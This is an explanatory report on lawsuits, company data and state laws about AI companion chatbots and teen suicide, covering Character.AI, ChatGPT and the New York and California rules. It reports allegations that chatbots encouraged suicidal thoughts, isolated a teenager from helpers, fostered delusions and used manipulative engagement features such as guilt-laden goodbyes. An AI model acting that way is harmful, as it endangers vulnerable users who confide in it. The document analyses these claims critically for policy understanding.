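Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. According to the Indiana Daily Student, she alleged that it had failed to prevent her son from forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and had not responded properly when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

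In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Garcia, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google had agreed to settle, so no jury would decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Both sides agree that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT. His parents allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. In its response to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

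Adam was using an assistant, not a companion app, although news stories often mention the two deaths together as examples of the dangers of AI companions. His case has no direct bearing on the apps in Sensor Tower's companion total. It does suggest that both kinds of app carry the risk, since a teenager can confide in either.

Cases like these provide details that surveys and trials lack. A chat log records the exchange in order, so it can show whether the chatbot offered a crisis line, changed the subject or agreed with a dangerous idea. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal what its staff knew. A single recorded case of a chatbot encouraging someone to harm themselves is enough to show that its safeguards can fail.

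But a case can't show how often such harm occurs. Suppose an app has a million users and no effect on their risk of suicide. If ten in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 100 of the app's users would still die that way in a year. To find out whether the app raised the risk, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, and because suicide is rare, they would need a very large number of people in each group.

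The cases that reach court do not represent users in general either. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, connect them to the death and persuade a lawyer that the claim is strong. People who believe a chatbot saved their lives have no reason to sue. The 30 students who told Maples and colleagues that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide are also individual cases. Subtracting one set of cases from the other would not give a net effect.

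Companies can estimate how many of their users are in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not measure how often ChatGPT made matters better or worse for them.

### The states' suits and the end of Character.AI as a company

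Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Tech Policy Press, which reported the suits in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also counted more than a dozen private suits against the company.

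The states' claims are also allegations, but they differ from the families' claims. A claim that a company misled the public depends mainly on whether what it said about safety was true. The states could win without establishing what caused any particular death, and a win would provide little evidence about the average user's mental health.

By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It announced the ban in October 2025, and the ban took full effect late that November. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The ban may be one reason hours on companion apps levelled off. Studies of teenagers on Character.AI from before the ban describe a service that no longer exists in that form.

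On 12 October 2026, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's report, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, but that doesn't establish that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. Running a popular chatbot is expensive, and an app that people use for many hours can still earn little from them.

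The bankruptcy meant that a buyer might acquire users' private conversations. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3 percent of its former value, although a court still had to approve the sale. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

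Someone whose partner is a character on a companion app could lose that partner, or find it changed, if the app is sold or redesigned. Dating apps carry no close equivalent of this risk, because couples who met on Tinder would still have each other if it closed. De Freitas and colleagues note that some users responded with something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Anthony told the student newspaper that losing his Replika girlfriend would feel like the death of a partner.

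### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have laws in force specifically for companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

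California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a company to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to publish its procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People injured because a company broke the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

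California defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet someone's social needs over repeated conversations. That definition could include ChatGPT, which makes sense for a safety law given the Raine case.

The crisis procedures address the most serious allegation in the lawsuits. The three-hour reminders probably matter less, because people who use chatbots for companionship would average 44 minutes a day on the earlier rough estimate, and most would never see one. Reminding people that a character is artificial may not change much either, since Anthony knows his girlfriend is an AI and loves her anyway. Rauh and colleagues argue similarly about European rules that a single notice is not enough when the rest of the app encourages frequent, intimate conversation. Neither state's law specifically bans daily rewards or manipulative goodbyes.

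From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, which court cases can't show. A high number could mean that an app attracts many people in distress or that it is good at recognising them, so researchers would still need to know what happened to those users afterwards.
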